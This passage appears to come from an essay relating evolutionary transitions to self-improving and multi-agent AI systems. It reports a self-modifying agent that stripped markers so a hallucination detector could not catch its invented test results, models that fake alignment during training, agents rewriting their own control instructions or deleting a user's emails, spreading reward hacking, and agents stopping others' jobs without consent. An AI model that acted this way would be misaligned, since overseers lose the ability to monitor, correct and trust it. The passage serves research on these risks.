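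Different cell types, and even the ability to heal, are therefore weak evidence that selection has acted on groups. The Avida experiments provide better evidence because sterile cells became common only when work damaged the cells that did it.

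## AI systems that add a level of control above themselves

A single AI system can go through a metasystem transition without joining a group, because Turchin's definition allows the new level of control to govern just one system. Engineers can add a controller above it. It would be more surprising if training produced the controller, or if the system built one by rewriting itself. Neither case would be a transition in individuality unless things that had been copied separately could afterwards be copied only together.

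### Why evolved networks become hierarchical

Networks of neurons and genes tend to be hierarchical, with modules made up of smaller modules. To investigate why, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, evolved simulated neural networks to solve logic problems in which the final answer depended on the answers to sub-problems. In one treatment, selection favoured only good performance. In the other, it also favoured lower connection costs.

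Although the problems were hierarchical, the networks became hierarchical only with a connection cost. Networks with the cost became modular too, performed better and adapted faster than those without it. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), a review, reports that they also solved significantly more of the sub-problems.

A small example shows why a connection cost might have this effect. Suppose a network with eight inputs in four pairs has to check whether both inputs in each pair are on, then whether at least one pair in each half passes, and finally whether both halves pass. A network that works out each partial answer once needs 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 connections. If every unit is connected to every unit in the layer below, the same three layers have 32 + 8 + 2 = 42. Both networks can give the right answers, so selection for performance alone doesn't favour the simpler one, but a connection cost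 does. The simpler network should also be easier to adapt, because a mutation is likely to change one partial answer without affecting the others.

In this kind of hierarchy, the upper units combine results from the lower ones but do not control them. Genes can form a hierarchy that does involve control. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe master genes that switch whole cascades of other genes on or off. In one experiment on fruit flies, changing the regulation of eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. Mengistu and colleagues explain how a layered structure can evolve, but its top layer can control the lower ones only if signals also run downwards.

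### Models that learn to search

Developers usually train large AI models by gradient descent rather than evolution, repeatedly adjusting a model's weights a little in the direction that reduces its errors. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that this process might produce a model that itself searches through possible actions and chooses the one that best meets some internal goal. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser.

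They start from the fact that training is itself a search for weights that perform well. Some tasks involve too many situations for a model to store a good response to each one. A general procedure for working out responses would handle them all, and it may be simpler than a long list of rules and so easier for training to find.

But training only tests what the model does, so the training score can't distinguish two internal goals that lead to the same behaviour during training. Suppose a model learns to leave mazes whose exit doors are always red. "Find the exit" and "find something red" then earn the same score. In a maze with a blue exit and a red cupboard, a model with the second goal would skilfully go to the cupboard. Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, in which a model understands that it is in training and behaves as its developers want so that they won't change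 its goal. They presented these as possibilities and did not claim that existing models were mesa-optimisers.

Later experiments support different parts of the argument. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, but this doesn't show that it was searching, since a habit of running to the right would look the same. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of search in other systems. Networks trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, learned to plan several steps ahead, and there is evidence that language models plan when they write rhyming poems. The planning in these cases seems to serve the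 task, so it doesn't show that a model's search can have a goal of its own.

A model that had learned to search would fit Turchin's formula well. A process that no engineer had added would choose among the model's fixed responses, much as thinking controls associations in his sequence. The biological definition is harder to meet. Erden and Faltings compare gradient descent to selection acting on an initial stock of random weight patterns. Gradient descent strengthens useful patterns and weakens others, but it cannot add new variation to what the network has learned without disrupting it. The patterns also have no offspring, so training a single model does not satisfy Lewontin's requirements, however elaborate the result.

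### A controller above a frozen model

Kobayashi and colleagues built a controller themselves and let it discover what to control. On a grid and in a physics simulation with a four-legged robot, an agent had to visit coloured locations in a certain order while avoiding walls. It received a single reward, only if it completed the whole route.

The researchers first trained a sequence model, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next action of agents that were already good at simpler routes. The training data did not include the agents' destinations, but simple classifiers could identify the current destination from the model's internal activity. This means the model had learned to represent it.

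This activity could also be steered. Let *e* be the list of numbers that represents the activity halfway through the model. The researchers replaced it with

*e* + *Ue*,

where *U* is a grid of numbers that they had trained for one destination. When they switched on the right *U* at the right time, the model completed longer routes than any in its training data, with destinations in new orders.

They then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce these steering signals. At each step *t*, it proposes a code *z̃*ₜ for a new signal, and a switch *β*ₜ between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to use:

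*z*ₜ = *β*ₜ*z̃*ₜ + (1 − *β*ₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁.

The previous signal continues while the switch is near 0, and the new one replaces it when the switch is near 1. The researchers did not give the metacontroller data on when destinations changed, but it learned to keep the switch near 0 most of the time and move it close to 1 at almost exactly those moments.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning chose among these codes instead of individual movements, which made the search much smaller. If a route takes 50 moves with four options each, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of moves, but only 32,768 possible sequences of five destinations, each with eight possible colours. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because a model that tried one movement after another completed a route only about once in a million attempts, so it almost never received a reward. With the metacontroller, the system learned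 to complete most routes.

None of the alternatives tested succeeded within a million attempts. In one, the switch was fixed at 1, so a new signal took over at every step. This is similar to testing a supposed regulator by disabling it. In another, the model and metacontroller trained together from the start, and the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again.

The last result suggests that a useful controller could form only above a lower level that was already working and no longer changing. That agrees with Turchin's argument that large systems must be built from smaller ones that work. The metacontroller is also a better example of control than many of his, because it reads the model's activity and acts on it throughout the task. But people decided to add a controller and where to connect it, and the system discovered only the destinations and when to switch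 between them. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and built to have this structure.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that can edit its own code could in principle add a controller that nobody planned. In 2003, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for practical AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

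Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The language model stays frozen, and only the program around it changes. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
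3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on an agent's score *α*, which is the share of tasks it solved, and on its number *n* of working offspring. The chance of being chosen is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

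An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% of the tasks but has no offspring has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent. Every agent with a less than perfect score keeps some chance of being selected.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one feature removed.

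| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the changes, agents could not use earlier gains to get better at rewriting. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24, so more than half of the improvement didn't require self-improvement. The archive mattered more, because the system made almost no progress without it. A system that kept only the latest version could not return to an earlier one after a bad change. Some agents that scored worse than their parents also had descendants that scored better than any agent before them.

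The 50% score on SWE-bench comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the advantage there is unlikely to be luck.

Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agents gained tools for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and began to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. With a newer language model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but this is less convincing for Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark with the model used during the run, up from the starting agent's 14.2%, but gained only a little over one percentage point with either of two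 other models. Much of its code may have compensated for weaknesses of the model used during the run.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign of cheating in the coding runs, but they did find it in a different experiment. The agents' language model sometimes claimed to have run a test when it hadn't, and made up the results. The researchers gave agents a score of up to 2 for avoiding this. To detect invented tests, the system added markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool, and checked whether the model had imitated those markers in its own text.

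One line of agents scored 1.67 through real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, without solving the problem. It removed the markers, against its instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when the code was visible. The agent affected its controller in the only way Turchin's account of control allows, by changing what the controller perceived.

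The loop that tests agents and picks parents is a controller in a fairly strict sense, since it uses test results to decide which agents to copy. It meets the part of Turchin's definition about controlling how new copies are produced. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues wrote this loop, and the agents can't edit it. When an agent rewrites its own code, it does the same kind of work as in its coding tasks and produces another agent of the same kind. This improves the existing level without adding a level of control above it.

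The agents meet Lewontin's requirements because they vary, inherit their parent's code, and leave unequal numbers of offspring. This is ordinary evolution, without a transition in individuality. Every agent has one parent and is copied individually throughout the run.

### Evolving the source of variation

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that suggests improvements never changes. Two years earlier, Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind had let part of such a procedure evolve in their system, Promptbreeder. Promptbreeder evolves prompts, which are written instructions for a language model. Each member of the population contains prompts for solving a task and a mutation-prompt that tells the model how to alter them, for instance by making them simpler.

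Two members compete on a sample of questions. The model then alters a copy of the winner, and the copy replaces the loser. Sometimes the model rewrites the mutation-prompt as well. Nothing tests a mutation-prompt directly, but one that tends to produce good task prompts is copied along with them. The broken repair gene in the bacterial mats spread in a similar way.

In Promptbreeder, mutation-prompts change task prompts, which direct the model. These seem to be two levels of control, but a mutation-prompt receives no information about how its changes turn out. Like the Fortran translator, it produces output without regulating it, and selection corrects the results. Fernando and colleagues wrote the higher-level instruction for rewriting mutation-prompts by hand, and it doesn't evolve. Under the biological definition, each member of the population is a unit of selection, but its prompts were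 paired from the start, so they did not lose an earlier independence.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the top level edit itself, because adding another level to rewrite the fixed instruction would leave that new level fixed in turn. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which can change any of the program's code, including its own. The researchers put hyperagents into the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and tested them on coding, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing reward functions to train a simulated robot.

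The table gives the median scores on new tasks, out of 1, over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

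The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed because its procedure for suggesting improvements applied only to coding. Hyperagents did significantly better than the original, but their lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. They seem to have matched an engineer's work, which is still notable. The zeros in the table exaggerate the progress somewhat. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, so some of the early improvement came from learning the format.

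Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general. They took hyperagents from these runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much it could improve a task agent. The median gain was zero for the original meta agent and 0.630 for the evolved hyperagents. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so most of what carried over was skill at making improvements.

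That advantage shrank in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing, transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 and new ones 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Earlier experience helped the transferred hyperagents early on, but there is little evidence that it led to a higher final score.

The evolved meta agents had written tools for recording scores and keeping notes. In one case, a meta agent noted that a recent change had gone too far, because the agent now accepted 94% of papers and was right about only 52%. The meta agent then revised the instructions, aiming for the agent to reject 55 to 65% of papers and be right about 62 to 64%. This comes close to control in the strict sense, because the meta agent compared a result with a target and acted to reduce the difference, and nobody had programmed those particular targets.

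It is still doubtful that this was a new level. The meta agent was there from the beginning, with instructions to improve the program and access to earlier results. It became better at controlling the task agent, but the number of levels stayed the same. A program that can edit its own top level has less need for another level above it, so self-modification may make new levels less likely.

Hyperagents don't meet the biological definition of a transition either. The system copies the task agent and meta agent together, as if they were one larger unit, but the researchers joined them before the first round. The transfer experiment also shows that either part still works when paired with a different one.

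*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore become a parent if its descendants do well. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Live-SWE-Agent has no population of agents, so its self-modification involves no selection among them.

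*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls hyperagents and a related system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues claim less for hyperagents. Their system works on a fixed set of tasks, and in the main experiments people set the rules for scoring agents and choosing parents. They report early signs that agents could also improve how parents are chosen, but say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

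### How much AI research agents do

All these systems leave the language model unchanged. Training a new one is much more expensive, and the organisations that train models now use agents for part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

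Longer tasks still needed people more often. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

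These agents help produce their own successors, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produced only new versions of the code around a model. The figures measure how much of the work the agents do, but they give little evidence of who controls it. When an agent watches a training run and alerts a researcher, the researcher still decides whether to stop the run. Control would pass to the agents if they also set the targets and acted on the results. Agents could reach a high success rate on individual tasks long before or long after that.

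### Whether safety work should come first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that systems of this kind need safety research before people use them widely, a case they first made in 2025. Their main reason is that a safety test applies to a system as it was when tested. If the system keeps producing increasingly unpredictable things, a later one may be dangerous even though every earlier one was acceptable. For example, testing the tenth generation of a self-modifying agent may reveal little about the eightieth.

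They also argue that such systems have no fixed goal to check behaviour against, and that it is hard to trace how a particular result came about. Goals may also drift. For example, evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but people want things like sugar, which used to go along with survival.

Some of the evidence comes from OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own accounts and computers. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its memory to save space and lost an instruction to ask for confirmation. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but the second case is still worrying because the agent was changing the instructions meant to control it and had no archive or benchmark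 for detecting bad changes.

The formal part of the argument is weaker than these examples. Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which even a harmless random walk satisfies, so meeting it does not make a system dangerous, though unpredictability does make danger harder to rule out. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about drifting goals does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a strict trade-off, so that improving any two must worsen the third. They illustrate this with OpenClaw's rapid growth, during which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. But they do not prove it, and a better test could make a system safer without making it slower or less inventive.

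Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting does not show that a system will regulate itself safely elsewhere. This is a good reply, since agents can coordinate on something harmful. Others point out that open-ended search can make AI safer, for instance by finding unusual inputs that cause a model to fail. Sheth and colleagues agree, but say that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to foresee.

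A more sceptical objection is that nobody can effectively constrain such systems, and that trying would delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, only to have the risks analysed before deployment. That makes their position easier to accept but doesn't address whether constraints can work. If they can't, the analysis will help only if developers are willing to hold back a system that fails it.

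Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest one possible constraint, a part of the system that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. *Hyperagents* similarly keeps the scoring fixed and runs all code in an isolated environment. In the experiment with invented tests, however, the agents could not edit or see the detector, but they could edit the code that produced the signals it relied on. A fixed controller therefore also needs a source of information that the agents cannot change.

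## What populations of AI agents have organised by themselves

Developers also run AI agents in teams, where many copies of a language model share files, messages and budgets. Researchers have studied groups of up to 256 agents and found that they coordinate readily, sometimes in harmful ways. Designers have built most of the parts that direct whole teams, although a few agents have issued commands or interfered with others without being assigned that role. No group reproduced in any of these experiments.

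### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With three of the four language models tested, groups agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while the fourth took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

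Agents would also match if they all preferred the same letter. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all of them picked A from the start. To rule out such a shared preference, the researchers tested agents that had no history. With only Q and M to choose from, agents using the model Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically no different from chance. By their third encounter they picked M 56.3% of the time, and groups tended to settle on it.

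The preference came from how agents reacted to their experiences. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, picked M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, picked Q next only 45.1% of the time. Testing a single agent without a history would therefore miss the bias that appears in a population of these agents.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always played the other letter. This took between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Smaller groups failed, so the conventions could withstand some disturbance. The conventions persisted without a central controller because each agent repeated what had recently worked.

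### Dividing up a task

It is harder for identical agents to do different things. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a game in which each agent names a whole number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of their group or what the others chose, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target. Groups of people reliably solve this game by developing complementary roles.

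Riedl measured whether a group carries information that its members lack separately. Let *V*ₜ be the group's error in round *t*, and let *X*ₖ be how far agent *k*'s number in that round is from an equal share of the target. If *I* is mutual information, one of his scores is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

Suppose two agents each guess too high or too low at random. The error is large if they miss in the same direction and small if they miss in opposite directions, and it stays the same size in the next round. The present error then predicts the next one perfectly, which is worth 1 bit, while neither agent's number predicts anything alone, so *S* = 1. If each agent's number had predicted the next error perfectly, *S* would be 1 − 2 = −1, because the same bit is subtracted twice. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out a joint effect, and Riedl also used other measures.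 He compared the real games with shuffled versions too, for example by shifting each agent's guesses in time so that they no longer lined up with the others'.

Groups with plain instructions had joint information of this kind, but their members were poorly aligned with the goal. When Riedl gave each agent a different personality and background, the agents developed stable differences. These differences became complementary when he also told the agents to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that alignment and joint information predicted success only in combination (*p* = 0.014). A high score for joint information is therefore weak evidence of a well-organised group.

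Even a very small difference between agents can help them divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests between resources to complete eight jobs. The agents in a group each saw a different number, all saw the same number, or saw no number. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 5.12 with the same number and 6.00 with none. Groups using Gemini had a similar gain from different numbers, but agents using Haiku all requested the same resource in every condition.

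The two conditions with numbers used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped them. Agents requested the most popular resource about equally often in both. The improvement therefore came from having different agents in the same group. The researchers supplied the differences between agents, much as position on the grid did for the cloned organisms in Avida, and the agents used them to divide the work.

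### A world with lasting artefacts

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents have more freedom. Twenty agents start on a grid, where they must find food to survive and can live for at most 100 time steps. They can talk, give each other energy or steal it. An agent with enough energy can also produce an offspring, which inherits a slightly altered copy of its personality. Agents can leave written artefacts that others may read, edit or destroy, so information can remain after its author dies.

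The agents wrote maps, plans and rules for sharing energy. One guide listed jobs by personality, with open-minded agents exploring and anxious ones looking after safety. The agents worked out these jobs themselves, using personalities the designers had given them. To test what these artefacts contributed, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write artefacts but no agent could see them.

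| Average over five runs | Artefacts visible | Artefacts invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps the population lasted | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Artefacts written per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 |
| Complexity of artefacts (combined score) | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Groups showed the least division of labour and the least shared memory when agents could not see the artefacts, which is reasonable evidence that the artefacts helped agents coordinate. But populations that could read the artefacts did not last longer, so there is no sign that this coordination helped them survive.

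Late in one run, an artefact contained an order for all agents to report to a particular square and a threat against those who refused. Manifestos for independence appeared in response, and a later artefact contained a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. Nobody had assigned a commander, so this is the closest these agents came to creating a headquarters. The texts alone don't establish control in the strict sense, which would require the commander to notice which agents had stayed away and act until they came. An experimenter could begin to test this by deleting the order during a run and seeing whether agents moved differently.

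*TerraLingua* compares its communities to major evolutionary transitions because the communities share memory and divide labour. The comparison leaves out reproduction. Each agent can still reproduce alone, and the experiments did not show that communities produce new communities resembling them. The researchers' method of identifying communities also makes them look more like families. Their program gave a parent-child link 10 points and a message 0.5, so relatives were very likely to end up in the same community.

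### What successors inherit

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether cooperation can build up over generations. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor could give away some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. For example, if both have 10 units and the donor gives 5, the donor ends with 5 and the recipient with 20. All the agents can gain if they all give, but a donor keeps more in any single round by giving nothing.

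No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its recipient to return the favour. Donors did see how recipients had treated others, which meant that generosity could pay through reputation. In a standard model, agents that help only those with a good record can resist agents that never help if

*qb* > *c*,

where *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. Here *b* = 2*c*, so donors would need to know the record more than half the time. Agents that help everyone can still undermine this arrangement, because they also reward those who never give.

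After each game, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and this continued for ten generations. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged significantly higher scores than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish agents that didn't give, and did better still when they could spend their own resources to reduce another agent's. The GPT-4o agents became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

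Vallinder and Hughes point out that such agents meet Lewontin's requirements. In this experiment, the written strategy passed from one generation to the next. The group of 12 was not a unit of selection, because each run had only one group and agents competed for places within it. The researchers also imposed the generations and decided which agents survived. The experiment is good evidence that agents can inherit and improve ways of cooperating, but it doesn't test whether groups as wholes can inherit anything.

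In *TerraLingua*, agents copied and extended earlier artefacts, forming lines of descent. In the main condition, the longest line in each run averaged 175 steps, although an AI model inferred the links between artefacts from the logs. Most artefacts were close repeats of existing ones, so a long line can contain little change.

### How cheating spreads

Agents also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model.

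When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work that marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they saw this sentence. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Because that experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats, it gives a better estimate of a teammate's influence than the jump from 7% to 94%.

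Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When an audit note said that the cheat's acceptance had been reversed, 68% of agents still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass the test. Acceptance also signals that cheating is allowed.

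Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In smaller teams with one cheater and no labels on the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

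The habit was much weaker when a new agent took over. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued the same conversation cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Fresh agents that received only the earlier agents' notes cheated 39% of the time. Most of the effect therefore depended on the agent's memory of the conversation. The habit could pass to new agents more easily if developers let agents share full histories or trained new models on accepted work.

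These results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments are a better measure of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### When nobody takes charge

A team can also go wrong because every member leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

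It could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one unnecessarily, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The researchers could therefore see how far each team sacrificed safety to save money.

With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will handle another.

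Srinivasan and colleagues found that team members were less likely to test the finished program, and that those who noticed a danger were less likely to fix it. The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team in the sepsis task, averaged over the models. The last column shows the gain that remained after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

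| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

These behaviours seem to explain most of the difference between single agents and teams in this task, though they explained less of it in the news task. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer they were responsible for safety. Appointing a safety lead worked better because one agent had both the job of checking the whole program and permission to change any part of it. Adding a document listing the safety requirements made the improvement more reliable.

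The safety lead is a controller in the strict sense because it checks the program against a goal and acts to correct it. The ordinary team is the right comparison because it has the same programmers without the lead. The experiment shows that a controller can help a team, but it is not evidence that a team would create one by itself, since the researchers created the role and told the manager to assign it.

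*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people and had no common goal. In one setting, four to 16 agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. In a setting where agents booked clinic appointments, however, most models did at least as well without direct messages, probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

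Larger teams also had more idle members. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for one OpenAI model and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results of Claude teams of every size. With four or eight users, teams beat the single coordinator when the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value.

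In a third setting, agents placed shared orders and bookings, and often completed them before reading a message about what someone needed. Letting only a leader complete the order barely helped. With Opus 5, teams that had failed before succeeded 47% of the time with a leader and 46% when they tried again without one. They succeeded 73% of the time when the software made agents read their messages first. This simple rule for every agent worked better than a leader because the problem was that agents acted too early.

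Some agents took power that nobody had assigned to them. In the shared-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with interference usually had better overall results. This interference resembles the start of Turchin's account of how controllers emerge, in which one member gains power over the rest. But interfering occasionally is not the same as regulating the whole team, and Paliskara and colleagues think the teams did poorly partly because no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

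### Whether the models are repeating what they read

Language models are trained on much text about human groups, so the way they organise may come from that text. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the letter-matching experiment. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing. The agents in the experiment may therefore have reproduced a result they had learned in training.

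Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the game was presented to the models as one against a single partner. If each agent had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. Knowing that such games end in agreement also doesn't explain why a small minority could overturn a convention, or why groups favoured particular letters when single agents did not.

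This is a convincing defence of the claim that the agents influenced one another. It does not show where they learned to respond as they did, and they may well have learned it from text. But a group can coordinate through behaviour its members learned elsewhere, as people do when they follow a custom they learned from books.

The objection is stronger for *TerraLingua*, where agents wrote manifestos and set up a wiki. Models have read many examples of both, so these artefacts are poor evidence that the agents invented new forms of organisation. Norms were also most common, per community, when agents could not see any artefacts. The agents may have agreed on these norms in conversation, or the models may have learned them in training. A simple check would be to put a single agent in the same world and ask it to write whatever a community might need. If it produced much the same rules, interaction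 would have added little to their content.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have seen, or controlling what a model reads in training. Controlling the training text would be more informative about larger forms of organisation. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without descriptions of leaders, offices and institutions, then place both in the same world. If only the first produced commanders, the role probably came from human writing. If both did, they could remove the commanders and see whether the groups still held together.

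## Whether AI could start to evolve outside human control

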